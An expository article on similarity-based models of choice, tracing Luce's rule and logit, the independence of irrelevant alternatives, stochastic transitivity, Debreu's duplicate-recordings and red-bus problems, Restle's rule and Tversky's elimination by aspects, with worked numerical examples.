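# Elimination by aspects and similarity-based models of choice

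## Choice probabilities, logit and the problem of near-duplicates

In 1972 the psychologist Amos Tversky published elimination by aspects, a theory of how people choose one option from several. A person picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and rejects every option that lacks it. The person repeats this until one option remains. The theory belongs to a family of models in which a new option takes choices mainly from the options that resemble it. Psychologists proposed the first of these models in the 1960s. Economists later developed related models, such as nested logit, which sorts the options into groups, and used models of this kind to study how people choose between means of travel, occupations and cars.

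These models address a fault in logit, a simpler and very common rule. Logit uses one number for each option, its value, and does not account for how similar the options are, so it predicts the wrong choice probabilities when two options are nearly the same.

### Why the models use probabilities

People do not always choose the same way when they face the same options again, as they would if each person had a fixed ranking and always took the highest-ranked option. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee repeatedly offered people the same simple bets, with prizes of different sizes. With a fixed ranking, each person would have always refused the bet below some prize and always accepted it above that prize. Instead, acceptances rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, much like the curves psychologists obtain when people judge which of two sounds is louder. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*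 (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews this experiment and its successors, in which people typically changed their minds on about a quarter of the pairs of gambles they saw twice. The gambles in those pairs had nearly equal expected values, so some wavering was likely. In another of the reviewed experiments, John Hey had 53 people make a hundred choices between gambles in each of five sessions and paid them according to the outcomes. On average, participants changed 11 per cent of their choices from the first session to the second, and none repeated every choice. Hey did not let them answer "either", so part of the inconsistency may be indifference.

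Models of choice therefore predict how often a person chooses each option. The options available on one occasion form the *choice set*, A, and the *choice probability* P(x | A) is the probability that the person chooses x from A. P(x | A) can also represent the share of people in a population who choose x. A share of 60 per cent may mean that everyone chooses x on some occasions and not on others, or that 60 per cent of people always choose x and the rest never do. Data on shares alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

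### Luce's rule

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule that ties all these probabilities together. Each option x has a positive number v(x), and

P(x | A) = v(x) / Σ v(y), where the sum runs over every option y in A.

If three options have the values 3, 2 and 1, a person chooses them with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the last option is removed, the probabilities of the other two become 3/5 and 2/5. Only the ratios of the values matter, so multiplying all of them by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged.

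Because v(x) is positive, it can be written as the exponential of another number, u(x), which may be negative:

P(x | A) = exp(u(x)) / Σ exp(u(y)).

Economists call this form logit, machine-learning researchers call it softmax, and physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution. Many versions divide every u by a "temperature" T, a term taken from physics. When T is close to zero, the person almost always takes the best option, and when T is very large, she chooses almost evenly among the options. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) gives one derivation of the formula, which assumes that a person gets the highest expected value she can while keeping at least a certain amount of randomness in her choices. With two options, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing x over y is 1 / (1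 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y)))). If u(x) is one unit higher than u(y), this probability is 73 per cent.

Economists mostly derive logit differently, from the *random utility model*. On each occasion every option's value is a random draw, and the person takes the option with the highest value. Suppose that someone ranks coffee over tea over juice on 50 per cent of days, tea over juice over coffee on 30 per cent, and juice over coffee over tea on 20 per cent. She takes coffee on half of the days when all three drinks are available, and on 70 per cent of days when there is no juice. Luce's rule is a special case of this model. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) recount in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* that Block and Marschak proved that, for any Luce rule, some random utility model gives the same choice probabilities. Holman and Marley, and later Daniel McFadden, constructed one explicitly.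 In their construction the value of each option is a fixed part, u(x), plus an error drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape. The errors are independent across options, and this assumption causes the problem with near-duplicates.

### Conditions on choice probabilities

Under Luce's rule, the ratio of the probability of choosing x to that of choosing y is v(x) / v(y) in every choice set that contains both, because the sum in the denominator cancels. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is on offer. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), and it can be tested against data. If people choose x three times as often as y when only those two are offered, and an added third option draws 20 per cent of the choices, x must get 60 per cent and y 20 per cent. The coffee drinker's choices violate IIA because her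 odds of coffee to tea are 7 to 3 without juice and 5 to 3 with it.

Luce linked the condition to the principle of the same name in Kenneth Arrow's work on social choice. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) makes the link exact by proving that a rule for random choice satisfies Luce's axiom only if it meets two requirements. The options with any chance of being chosen must be the best ones under some preference, as Arrow's principle requires, and their probabilities must fit together as conditional probabilities do.

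Psychologists have more often tested a weaker form of IIA, which concerns only the order of the choice probabilities. If people choose x over z at least as often as they choose y over z, the same should hold when another option replaces z. Rieskamp and colleagues describe an experiment by Jerome Busemeyer in which two gambles both paid nothing on average, but one had a spread of outcomes ten times as large as the other. When the alternative was a sure loss of one cent, people chose the low-spread gamble 75 per cent of the time and the high-spread gamble 56 per cent. When the alternative was a sure gain of one cent, the figures were 30 and 50 per cent, reversing the order. Busemeyer and James Townsend explain this by how easily people can tell the options apart. When a gamble's outcomes are all close to zero, people can easily see that it is better than losing a cent and worse than gaining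 one.

*Regularity* is the condition that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing any other option. If 40 per cent of people choose x from x and y, then at most 40 per cent choose x when z is added. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, because an option with the highest utility of three also has the highest utility in any pair that includes it. The coffee drinker's choices satisfy regularity but violate IIA, so a model can account for similarity by dropping IIA while keeping regularity.

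The remaining conditions concern pairs. Ordinary transitivity means that someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The probabilistic version comes in three strengths. Suppose a person chooses x over y 60 per cent of the time and y over z 70 per cent of the time.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that she choose x over z at least 50 per cent of the time.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires at least 60 per cent, the smaller of the two figures.
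- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires at least 70 per cent, the larger.

Luce's rule implies the strong condition: if v(x) is at least v(y) and v(y) is at least v(z), the odds of x over z cannot be lower than the odds in either of the other pairs. Tversky and Edward Russo proved in 1969 that strong transitivity and the order form of IIA are equivalent. The evidence goes against both. Barbara Mellers and her collaborators had people choose between pairs of three gambles: a 29 per cent chance of $3, a 5 per cent chance of $17.50 and a 9 per cent chance of $9.70. People chose the $3 gamble over the $17.50 gamble 59 per cent of the time, the $17.50 gamble over the $9.70 gamble 72 per cent of the time, and the $3 gamble over the $9.70 gamble only 51 per cent of the time. These choices satisfy weak transitivity but violate the moderate and strong conditions. Mellers and Karen Biagini attributed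 the violation to similarity. Chances of 5 and 9 per cent look much alike, so people attend to the prizes, and $17.50 looks far better than $9.70.

In Clyde Coombs and Dean Pruitt's experiment on gambles, a quarter of all triples also violated strong transitivity. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) observes that the established models of choice between two options, including Luce's, impose strong transitivity and ignore how differentiated the options are.

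Weak transitivity has held up much better. In 1969 Tversky found people who violated it when choosing between pairs of five gambles, which ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Some participants mostly chose the larger prize when the two gambles were adjacent in the series, but the better chance of winning when they were at opposite ends, so their preferences formed a cycle. He had selected these participants because they had been inconsistent before. Rieskamp and colleagues judge such cycles real but rare, and would keep weak transitivity as a general condition on models.

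### Debreu's recordings

The best-known objection to Luce's rule comes from the economist Gerard Debreu, who made it in 1960. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) quotes it at length. A listener chooses among three recordings, one of the Debussy quartet and two of Beethoven's eighth symphony by the same orchestra under different conductors. He chooses Debussy over either Beethoven with probability 3/5 and is indifferent between the two Beethovens. Under Luce's rule, these pairwise probabilities determine the probabilities when all three recordings are available. If each Beethoven has the value 2, Debussy must have the value 3, because 3/(3 + 2) is 3/5. The probability of choosing Debussy from all three is then 3/(3 + 2 + 2), or 3/7. Adding a second recording of the same symphony therefore makes the listener more likely to choose Beethoven than Debussy.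 Intuitively, the probability of Debussy should stay at 3/5, and each Beethoven should have probability 1/5.

Later writers changed the example to a choice of transport and made the initial odds even. In the version that Evans and Prokopenko work through, a traveller is indifferent between a car and a blue bus, and so takes each half of the time. She is then also offered a red bus, which differs from the blue one only in colour, and she does not care about colour. Under IIA, the odds of car to blue bus stay at one to one, and her indifference makes the odds of blue bus to red bus one to one as well. The three probabilities are therefore equal, and the car's falls from 1/2 to 1/3. One would expect her to keep driving half of the time and to take each bus a quarter of the time. The error grows as more copies are added, and with nine colours of bus, logit predicts that she will drive on one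 trip in ten.

Logit overstates the effect of adding a second bus because it gives each bus an independent error, which makes it more likely that at least one bus beats the car. Suppose instead that the traveller's liking for buses varies from day to day. On a day when the blue bus appeals to her, the red bus appeals just as much, so the red bus never beats the car on a day when the blue bus would have lost to it. A random utility model whose errors are positively correlated across similar options can therefore keep the probability of choosing the car at 1/2.

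Economists who estimate such models call this the "duplicates problem". Gul and colleagues add that whether two options are duplicates depends on the person and cannot be determined from the objects alone, since a traveller who loves red does not regard the two buses as the same. They use a behavioural test, under which two options are duplicates if replacing one with the other leaves the choice probabilities of all the remaining options unchanged.

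The problem can also arise without exact copies. Suppose a large airline flies to two destinations and two small airlines fly to one each. A traveller cares equally about the destinations and not at all about the airline. Given a choice between the large airline and either small one, she takes the large airline 3/4 of the time, because half of the time she favours the destination that only it serves, and otherwise she picks evenly between the two. When all three are on offer, the large airline and one small airline serve whichever destination she favours, so she takes the large airline 1/2 of the time. Luce's rule gives 3/5, using the values 3, 1 and 1 that fit the pairwise choices. Most real cases lie between these airlines and the two buses. A *near-duplicate* is an option that shares almost everything the chooser cares about with another option on offer.

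### Inferring values from choices

So far the values have come first and the choices have followed from them. A *value learner* is a system that works in the other direction and infers what people value from the choices they make. It cannot do so from the choices alone. If it assumed that people always take the best option, someone who chose x on Monday and y on Tuesday from the same pair would fit no values at all except a tie. It needs an *observation model*, an assumption about how likely each choice is, given a person's values. Bayes' rule then tells it how to learn: the probability of a set of values after seeing a choice is proportional to the probability of that choice under those values, times the probability that the values had beforehand. In symbols, with v for a candidate set of values,

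P(v | x, A) = P(x | A, v) · P(v) / Σ P(x | A, v′) · P(v′),

where the sum runs over all the candidates v′, and P(x | A, v) is the observation model. Suppose that a learner thinks it equally likely that a traveller values the car and the bus the same and that she values the car three times as highly, and then sees her take the car. Under Luce's rule the choice had probability 1/2 in the one case and 3/4 in the other, so the probability that she values the car more rises from 1/2 to 3/5. A different observation model would have put other numbers in place of the 1/2 and the 3/4, and the learner would have drawn a different conclusion from the same trip.

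## The first models in which shared features cancel, 1961 to 1971

Debreu's objection to Luce's rule needs three options, but similarity also matters when only two are on offer. In 1961 the psychologist Frank Restle published *Psychology of Judgment and Choice*, which contains a rule for choosing between two options that overlap. He treated each option as a set of features, which Tversky later called *aspects*. An option either has an aspect or lacks it, and every aspect has a positive weight, which represents how much it matters to the person choosing. Aspects that both options have cancel, so only the ones that distinguish the options count:

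P(x over y) = w(x − y) / [w(x − y) + w(y − x)].

Here w(x − y) is the total weight of the aspects that x has and y lacks, and w(y − x) is the total weight of those that y has and x lacks.

The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* describe a mental process that produces this formula. The person draws an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If only one option has that aspect, she chooses that option. Otherwise she draws again. Suppose that 30 per cent of the total weight belongs to aspects only x has, 10 per cent to aspects only y has, and 60 per cent to aspects they share. Each draw is three times as likely to lead her to choose x as y, and drawing a shared aspect leads to another draw with the same probabilities. She therefore chooses x 3/4 of the time, however many draws she needs.

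If two options have no aspects in common, nothing cancels and the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, with each option's total weight as its value. If they overlap, she is more likely to choose the option with the greater total weight than she would be if the same totals had no overlap. Suppose x has a total weight of 12 and y has a total weight of 10. With no overlap, she chooses x with probability 12/22, or 55 per cent. If the two share aspects weighing 9, the remainders are 3 and 1, and the probability rises to 75 per cent. If they share aspects weighing 10, y has nothing that x lacks, and she always chooses x.

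The formula can be rewritten to show this directly. Let w(x) and w(y) be the total weights, and let D(x, y) be the weight of all the aspects that distinguish the two options. Then

P(x over y) = 1/2 + [w(x) − w(y)] / [2 D(x, y)].

The probability depends on how much better x is, relative to how much the options differ overall. Economists still use this idea. In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) assume that two options are easier to compare when they share more features, for a given difference in value, and when one is closer to being better in every respect. Their measures, built on these assumptions, predict errors and inconsistency in experiments on choices between two options.

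### Paris, Rome and a dollar

In the standard illustration, a traveller is indifferent between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome, which each weigh 1,000 and have nothing relevant in common. A travel agent then offers the same Paris trip with a dollar added, which raises its weight to 1,001. If she compares this offer with the original Paris trip, everything cancels except the dollar, so she chooses the offer with probability 1/(1 + 0), or 1. If she compares it with Rome, nothing cancels, so she chooses it with probability 1001/2001, or about 0.5002. Both results seem right, because a free dollar should settle a choice between otherwise identical trips but hardly affect a choice between two cities she likes equally.

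A Bradley–Terry model cannot give both probabilities. Because she chooses evenly between Paris and Rome, the two must have the same value, so Paris with a dollar must be chosen equally often over either. If its value is 99 times that of plain Paris, she takes the dollar 99 per cent of the time, but she also chooses Paris with a dollar over Rome 99 per cent of the time. If its value is only a thousandth higher, she chooses almost evenly between it and Rome, as she should, but she turns down the free dollar almost half the time. Changing the temperature in the logit formula does not help, because it moves both probabilities together. The same problem affects every model in which each option has one number and the choice probability depends only on the two numbers.

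Görür, Jäkel and Rasmussen (2006), in *A Choice Model with Infinitely Many Latent Features*, credit the example to Tversky and use a version with four trips, in which the bonus is also available for Rome. When the traveller chooses between Paris with the bonus and Rome with the bonus, the bonus cancels and the traveller is indifferent again. Features shared by all the trips, such as a flight or a destination in Europe, also cancel.

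In the first comparison, the strict rule gives plain Paris a probability of zero, which is a problem with real data because a person may choose it absent-mindedly. Görür and colleagues therefore assume that the person picks at random on 1 per cent of occasions, which lowers the probability of taking the bonus from 1 to 0.995.

### Which conditions the rule keeps

Restle's rule violates strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if x is chosen over y and y over z at least half the time, x must be chosen over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The traveller always chooses the bonus trip over plain Paris and chooses evenly between Paris and Rome, so she should always choose the bonus trip over Rome. Restle's rule predicts that she does so only about half the time.

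The rule satisfies the two weaker forms of transitivity. An option wins at least half the time exactly when its total weight is at least as high as the other option's, so preferences cannot form a cycle and weak transitivity holds.

Proving moderate transitivity, which replaces the larger figure with the smaller one, takes one more step. An aspect that distinguishes x from z must also distinguish y from one of them, because y either has it or lacks it. D(x, z) is therefore at most D(x, y) + D(y, z). The difference in total weight between x and z equals the difference between x and y plus the difference between y and z. Dividing this sum by D(x, y) + D(y, z) gives a ratio that lies between the ratios for the two pairs. The ratio for x and z is at least as large, because D(x, z) is no larger than D(x, y) + D(y, z). The choice of x over z is thus at least as decisive as the less decisive of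 the other two choices.

The rule therefore cannot reproduce the choices among the three gambles that Mellers and her collaborators used, whatever aspects one assigns to the gambles, because those choices violated the moderate condition. The evidence is somewhat indirect because, as Rieskamp and colleagues explain, participants rated how strongly they preferred one gamble to the other, and the reported percentages were converted from those ratings.

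### Experiments with pairs

In a 1969 study of how similarity affects choices between two options, Tversky and Russo proved that strong transitivity is equivalent to the order form of IIA. Under the order form, if option x is at least as likely as option y to be chosen over one alternative, the same is true for every alternative.

The order form implies strong transitivity. Suppose that x beats y at least half of the time, that y beats z at least half of the time, and that an option has an even chance against itself. Then x does at least as well against y as y does against itself, so by the order form x does at least as well as y against z. Similarly, y does at least as well against z as z does against itself, so y does at least as well as z against x, which means that x beats z at least as often as it beats y. Together, these two results are strong transitivity. Conversely, strong transitivity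 implies that the winner of a pair does at least as well as the loser against any third option, which gives the order form, though exact ties need some care.

The trips violate both conditions. Plain Paris and Rome do equally well against Rome, but against Paris with a dollar, plain Paris is never chosen and Rome is chosen almost half of the time.

Tversky later proved that whenever the order form holds, a model with one number per option can describe the choices. An experiment that finds real violations of strong transitivity therefore counts against every model of that kind, including Luce's. Rieskamp and colleagues list many such experiments, including Tversky and Russo's. In 1962 Betty Griswold and Luce had people choose between gambles with cigarettes as prizes, and 26 per cent of all triples violated strong transitivity.

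In 1971, Donald Rumelhart and James Greeno ran the experiment closest to Restle's idea. They showed students pairs of names from a list of nine celebrities (three politicians, three athletes and three film stars) and asked which person they would rather talk to for an hour. The groups made some pairs more similar than others, since two politicians presumably have more in common than a politician and an athlete. Strong transitivity failed in 46 per cent of the triples, and Restle's rule fitted the choices better than Luce's.

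An example shows how the groups could produce such violations. Suppose one politician has a total weight of 12 and another has 10, with 8 of that weight in common, while a film star has a weight of 10 and shares nothing with either. The first politician beats the film star 55 per cent of the time, at 12 against 10. Between the two politicians the shared weight cancels, leaving 4 against 2, so the first beats the second 67 per cent of the time. Luce's rule would require the two percentages to be equal, because the second politician and the film star are evenly matched.

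The better fit is weaker evidence than it may seem. Luce's rule is the special case of Restle's in which nothing overlaps, so Restle's rule can never fit the same data worse, and the improvement has to be larger than its extra weights would bring by chance. The figures also pool the choices of many students, who may have had different tastes. Suppose that half of them value two politicians and a film star at 8, 4 and 1, the other half value them at 2, 1 and 4, and every student follows Luce's rule exactly. Overall, the first politician beats the second 67 per cent of the time, the second is even with the film star, and the first beats the film star 61 per cent of the time. This violates strong transitivity, although no student has cancelled shared features. The experiment therefore shows that similarity affects the shares in a population, but not that each person ignores shared features.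 Researchers have since reanalysed the celebrity data with feature trees and with methods that infer the features from the choices.

### Three or more options

Restle's formula covers only pairs, but Debreu's recordings raise a problem about three options. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak took up that problem in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (1963), which describes an experiment with gambles designed to decide between two models of choice. Their introductory example, which has the same form as Debreu's, is a person who usually chooses tea over coffee and is then offered a tray with one cup of tea and two of coffee. If she chooses tea 3/5 of the time when there is one cup of each, Luce's rule implies that she will choose it only 3/7 of the time from the tray, although the second cup of coffee gives her nothing new.

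*Heuristic Choice Models* describes a tournament that Restle proposed for larger choice sets. The person compares two of the options, then compares the winner with the next option, and so on through the set. The result depends on the order. If she compares the two coffees first, the tea has to win only one comparison, and she chooses it 60 per cent of the time. If the tea is in the first pair, it has to win twice, and she chooses it 36 per cent of the time. When the first pair is drawn at random, the average is 44 per cent, just above the 43 per cent that Luce's rule gives.

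For the car and the two buses, the random tournament gives the same answer that people objected to in logit. All three pairs are even or nearly even, so each option wins about a third of the time. Any other rule that uses only the pairwise probabilities and treats the options alike must give the same result. Three options with nothing in common could also produce three even pairs, so it is impossible to tell from these probabilities which two options are the buses.

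A better rule would have to use the aspects themselves, but the two most obvious ways to extend the cancellation to three options both fail. Suppose the car's aspects weigh 1,000, the buses share aspects weighing 1,000, and each bus has a colour weighing 1. The first way cancels only the aspects that all three options share. There are none, so the weights stay at 1,000, 1,001 and 1,001, and the traveller drives about a third of the time, as under logit. The second cancels every aspect that any two options share. Each bus then keeps only its colour, and the traveller drives on 1,000 trips out of 1,002.

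Restle's rule is hard to extend beyond two options because an aspect can then belong to more than one option but not to all of them. If the options are a car, a red bus and a blue bus, being a bus distinguishes both buses from the car. It should therefore affect the choice between driving and taking a bus, but it cannot help with the choice between the two buses. This problem does not arise with two options, because every aspect belongs either to one of them or to both.

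## Elimination by aspects, 1972

In *Elimination by aspects*, Tversky (1972) extended the use of aspects to choices among three or more options by assuming that a person considers one aspect at a time and rejects the options that lack it. If she first thinks of taking a bus, she rejects the car and keeps both buses, and then needs another aspect to choose between them. Most of the proofs are in a companion paper from the same year, Tversky's *Choice by elimination*.

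### The procedure

Each option is again a set of aspects with positive weights. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) explain in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* that an aspect can be a property, such as a colour, or a threshold on a quantity, such as a price below a certain amount. Thresholds let the theory cover prices, distances and probabilities. A meal that costs $18 has the aspects "under $30" and "under $20", while a meal that costs $25 has only the first.

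The person chooses as follows.

1. She ignores every aspect that all the remaining options have, and every aspect that none of them has.
2. She draws one of the other aspects, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. She rejects every remaining option that lacks this aspect.
4. If more than one option remains, she goes back to the first step.

Each round rejects at least one option, so a choice among n options takes at most n − 1 rounds. The procedure fails to narrow the options to one only if the remaining options have exactly the same aspects. For that case, Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, add the rule that the chooser picks one of them with equal probability. They illustrate the procedure with a diner who rejects the dishes that cost too much, then those with meat, then those without pasta, and is left with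 mushroom ravioli.

The chooser never adds up the weights of an option's aspects, so its other strengths cannot make up for lacking the aspect she has just drawn. Someone looking for a flat who draws "has a balcony" rejects a flat without one, even if it is cheaper, larger and closer to work than the others. The weights affect how often this happens. If the balcony has a small weight, she will rarely draw it before low rent, so she will usually choose the cheap flat.

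Tversky attributed the choice probabilities to a person being in different states of mind at different times, rather than to chance between one rejection and the next. In a passage that Kohli and Jedidi quote, he describes each sequence of aspects as a state of mind that leads to one particular choice, so that the choice at any given moment is "entirely deterministic".

### The formula for any choice set

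The choice probabilities follow from the procedure by looking one draw ahead. Write w(a) for the weight of aspect a, and A_a for the options in the choice set A that have it. Then

P(x | A) = Σ w(a) · P(x | A_a) / Σ w(b).

The lower sum runs over every aspect b that some but not all options in A have. The upper sum includes only those that x has, because drawing any other aspect eliminates x. Each term in the upper sum multiplies an aspect's weight by the probability that x survives the rest of the process. A_a is always smaller than A, so applying the formula repeatedly eventually leads to sets with a single option, which is chosen with probability 1.

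For three options x, y and z it is practical to write everything out. Aspects that belong to exactly the same options always have the same effect, so one can add up their weights. Let q_x be the weight of the aspects that only x has, q_xy the weight of those that x and y have and z lacks, and so on for the other options and pairs. If K is the sum of all six weights,

P(x | {x, y, z}) = [q_x + q_xy · P(x | {x, y}) + q_xz · P(x | {x, z})] / K.

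The three terms in the brackets correspond to the three ways the person can end up choosing x. She may draw an aspect that only x has, which eliminates y and z. She may draw one that x shares with y, which eliminates z, and then choose x over y. Or she may draw one that x shares with z, which eliminates y, and then choose x over z.

Aspects that all three options share do not appear in the formula, because drawing one would eliminate none of them. But whether an aspect is shared depends on which options are available. If every holiday in a brochure begins with a flight, a fear of flying has no effect on which one someone books. It matters once staying at home is also an option, because the flight then distinguishes the holidays from staying at home.

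With two options, the shared aspects drop out and the first draw from the others settles the choice, so

P(x | {x, y}) = (q_x + q_xz) / (q_x + q_xz + q_y + q_yz).

This is Restle's rule. The aspects that x shares with the absent option z count in full here, because y lacks them.

Luce's rule is another special case. If no two options share an aspect, the first aspect drawn eliminates every option except the one that has it, so each option wins in proportion to its total weight. Tomlinson and Benson use this to show that EBA can reproduce any logit model by giving each option a single aspect of its own, weighted by the exponential of the option's value. Adding aspects that all the options share would not change the choice probabilities.

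### A car and two buses

Suppose a traveller can choose between a car, a red bus and a blue bus. The car's aspects have a total weight of 10. The buses share aspects with a total weight of 9, and each has its own colour with a weight of 1, so each bus also has a total weight of 10. The car shares no aspects with either bus.

Choices between any two of the options split evenly. The car and a bus share no aspects, so nothing cancels and their weights are 10 and 10. The two buses have weights of 1 and 1 after the 9 they share cancels. To match these even splits, logit has to assign all three options the same value, and therefore a probability of one third each.

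Under EBA, the weights that matter when all three are available are 10 for the car, 9 for the shared bus aspects and 1 for each colour, or 21 altogether. The traveller takes the car if she draws one of its aspects, which has probability 10/21, or 0.476. She takes the red bus if she draws red, or if she draws a shared bus aspect and then prefers red to blue:

P(red bus) = (1 + 9 × 1/2) / 21 = 5.5/21 = 0.262.

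The blue bus has the same probability as the red bus. Before the blue bus was added, the car and the red bus each had probability 1/2. Adding it lowered the car's probability by 0.024 and lowered that of the red bus, which it resembles, by 0.238, about ten times as much.

The car's probability falls below 1/2 because colour still matters a little to this traveller. On some days she draws a bus's colour first, which eliminates the car, and a second bus adds a second colour she can draw. As the weight of the colours goes to zero, with the total weight of each bus held at 10, the car's probability approaches 1/2.

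Kohli and Jedidi apply the same reasoning to Debreu's recordings. They give Debussy one aspect, both Beethovens a common aspect for the symphony, and each Beethoven a small aspect for what distinguishes it from the other. If the Debussy aspect has a weight of 3, the symphony aspect 2, and the distinguishing aspects almost 0, the listener chooses Debussy over either Beethoven about 3/5 of the time. When all three recordings are available, he still chooses Debussy about 3/5 of the time and each Beethoven about 1/5 of the time, which matches intuition.

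The example extends easily to more buses. Let there be n of them, each with the same total weight as the car, and let θ be the *overlap share*, the fraction of a bus's weight that belongs to the aspects all the buses have in common. With the total weight of the car set to 1, the relevant weights are 1 for the car, θ for the common bus aspects, which count once however many buses there are, and 1 − θ for the distinctive aspects of each bus. The traveller takes the car with probability

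P(car) = 1 / (1 + θ + n(1 − θ)).

Logit, fitted to the even split between the car and any one bus, gives the car a probability of 1 / (1 + n) when there are n buses. The car's probability depends on the number of buses and the overlap share as follows.

| Overlap share θ | 1 bus | 2 buses | 9 buses | 100 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as logit) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.167 | 0.019 |
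| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.357 | 0.084 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the denominator, the car counts as one option and the n buses together count as θ + n(1 − θ) options. With an overlap share of 0.9, nine buses count as 1.8 options, compared with nine in logit. With an overlap share of 1, the buses count as one option however many there are, and the tie rule divides their half of the choices equally among them.

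For any overlap share below 1, the car's probability still falls towards zero as the number of buses grows, but more slowly than under logit. That is reasonable if the traveller cares about colour, since a bus company with a hundred colours will probably run one that she loves. If she does not care, θ is 1, and an estimate of 0.9 would make the predictions wrong. The error would be small with two buses, where the car's predicted probability would be 0.476 instead of 0.5, but with a hundred buses the model would predict that she drives on 8 per cent of her trips instead of half.

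The formula also assumes that the buses differ in unrelated ways. If several of the hundred buses were red, they would share the weight of that colour as well, and the car's share would be larger than the formula gives.

### The similarity effect

The *similarity effect* is the finding that a new option takes more choices from similar options than from dissimilar ones. *Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, a survey of this and two related effects, reports that the literature contains many conflicting definitions. A weak version requires only that the odds shift in favour of the dissimilar option, as they do when the second bus raises the odds of the car over the red bus from 1:1 to about 1.8:1. Even this shift contradicts Luce's rule. A strong version requires the ranking of the options to reverse, which no model with a single number for each option can produce.

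EBA can produce the reversal. *Heuristic Choice Models* gives an example with three cars, a Lexus, an Infiniti and a Focus. The Lexus and the Infiniti share aspects of quality and style that weigh 13. The Lexus also has unique aspects that weigh 1, and the Infiniti has unique aspects that weigh 2. The Focus has aspects of economy that weigh 12 and that neither of the others has. When only two cars are on sale, buyers choose the Focus over the Lexus 46 per cent of the time (12 out of 26) and over the Infiniti 44 per cent of the time (12 out of 27), so it loses to both. When all three are on sale, the weights add up to 28, and buyers choose the Focus 43 per cent of the time, the Infiniti 38 per cent and the Lexus 19 per cent. The Focus is now the most popular because the other two divide the buyers who want quality.

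A dealer who wants to sell the Focus could exploit this by putting a Lexus next to the Infiniti, although hardly any Focus buyer wants a Lexus. Tomlinson and Benson study the general problem of which options to add so that a chosen target becomes the favourite of as many people as possible among the original options. Under logit, added options can never change which of the original options a person is most likely to choose, because the odds between them stay fixed. Under EBA they can, but Tomlinson and Benson prove that finding the best set to add is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly when there are many candidates.

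Testing for the effect takes choices from pairs as well as from the full set, because the pairs supply the prediction that the third option should upset. Suppose that x and y are alike and z is different. If Luce's rule holds, the pairs fix how often people choose z from all three:

P(z | {x, y, z}) = 1 / (1 + odds of x over z + odds of y over z).

If people choose z half the time against each of the others, its predicted share among all three is one third, and if they choose it clearly more often than that, similarity has had an effect. For the Focus, the odds of choosing each of the other two over it are 14/12 and 15/12, so its predicted share is 29 per cent, well below the 43 per cent that EBA gives.

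Tversky's original demonstration of the similarity effect used squares containing dots, scholarship candidates and gambles. The gambles and candidates call for a preference or an evaluation, but the squares do not. In EBA, an aspect is any feature that can lead someone to keep one option and reject another, whether or not they like it, so the theory can apply to perceptual judgements as well as preferences.

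### EBA as a random utility model

For three options, EBA has five free parameters, because only the ratios of its six weights matter. Choices among these options also provide five independent probabilities, one for each of the three pairs and two for the full set. A close fit to such data is therefore not surprising. The theory can fail only because weights cannot be negative, which requires the choice probabilities to satisfy certain inequalities. Most of what Tversky proved about EBA concerns such inequalities.

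The central result is that EBA is a random utility model, meaning that some random ranking of the options, drawn afresh on each occasion, gives the same choice probabilities. This holds even though nobody in the theory compares the values of whole options. To see why, suppose that the person draws all the aspects in advance, one after another and without replacement, with heavier aspects tending to come earlier, and lists them in that order. When she has to choose, she works down the list and skips any aspect that cannot separate the remaining options. Skipping does not change the odds among the aspects that can separate them, so her choice probabilities are the same as if she drew the aspects one at a time. A fixed list also ranks all the options. The option she would choose from the full set comes first, the one she would choose if that option were removed comes second, and so on. The same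 ranking determines her choice from every smaller set.

For the car and the two buses, these rankings occur with the following frequencies in 42 occasions.

| Ranking, best first | Occasions out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Car, red bus, blue bus | 10 |
| Car, blue bus, red bus | 10 |
| Red bus, blue bus, car | 10 |
| Blue bus, red bus, car | 10 |
| Red bus, car, blue bus | 1 |
| Blue bus, car, red bus | 1 |

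The car comes first on 20 of the 42 occasions, matching the earlier probability of 0.476, and beats the red bus on 21, or half. The two buses are nearly always adjacent in the ranking. The car comes between them only when a colour came first on the list and the car then beat the other bus. Under logit with equal values, each of the six rankings would occur 7 times, so the car would come between the buses on 14 occasions. EBA thus gives the buses the correlated values needed to solve Debreu's problem, without anyone having to specify the correlations. Kohli and Jedidi later derived the whole theory from random utilities attached to the aspects.

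EBA implies *regularity*, as every random utility model does, so adding a second bus can never make the traveller more likely to drive. It therefore cannot account for later experiments in which adding an option made an existing one more popular.

### Transitivity in pairs

Since EBA coincides with Restle's rule for pairs, it satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity but can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Several experiments show this pattern. He and Natenzon reproduce a case from the 1969 study by Tversky and Russo, in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. Two rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half of the time. A third rectangle was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67 per cent when the shapes differed. Strong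 transitivity would require the two percentages to be equal.

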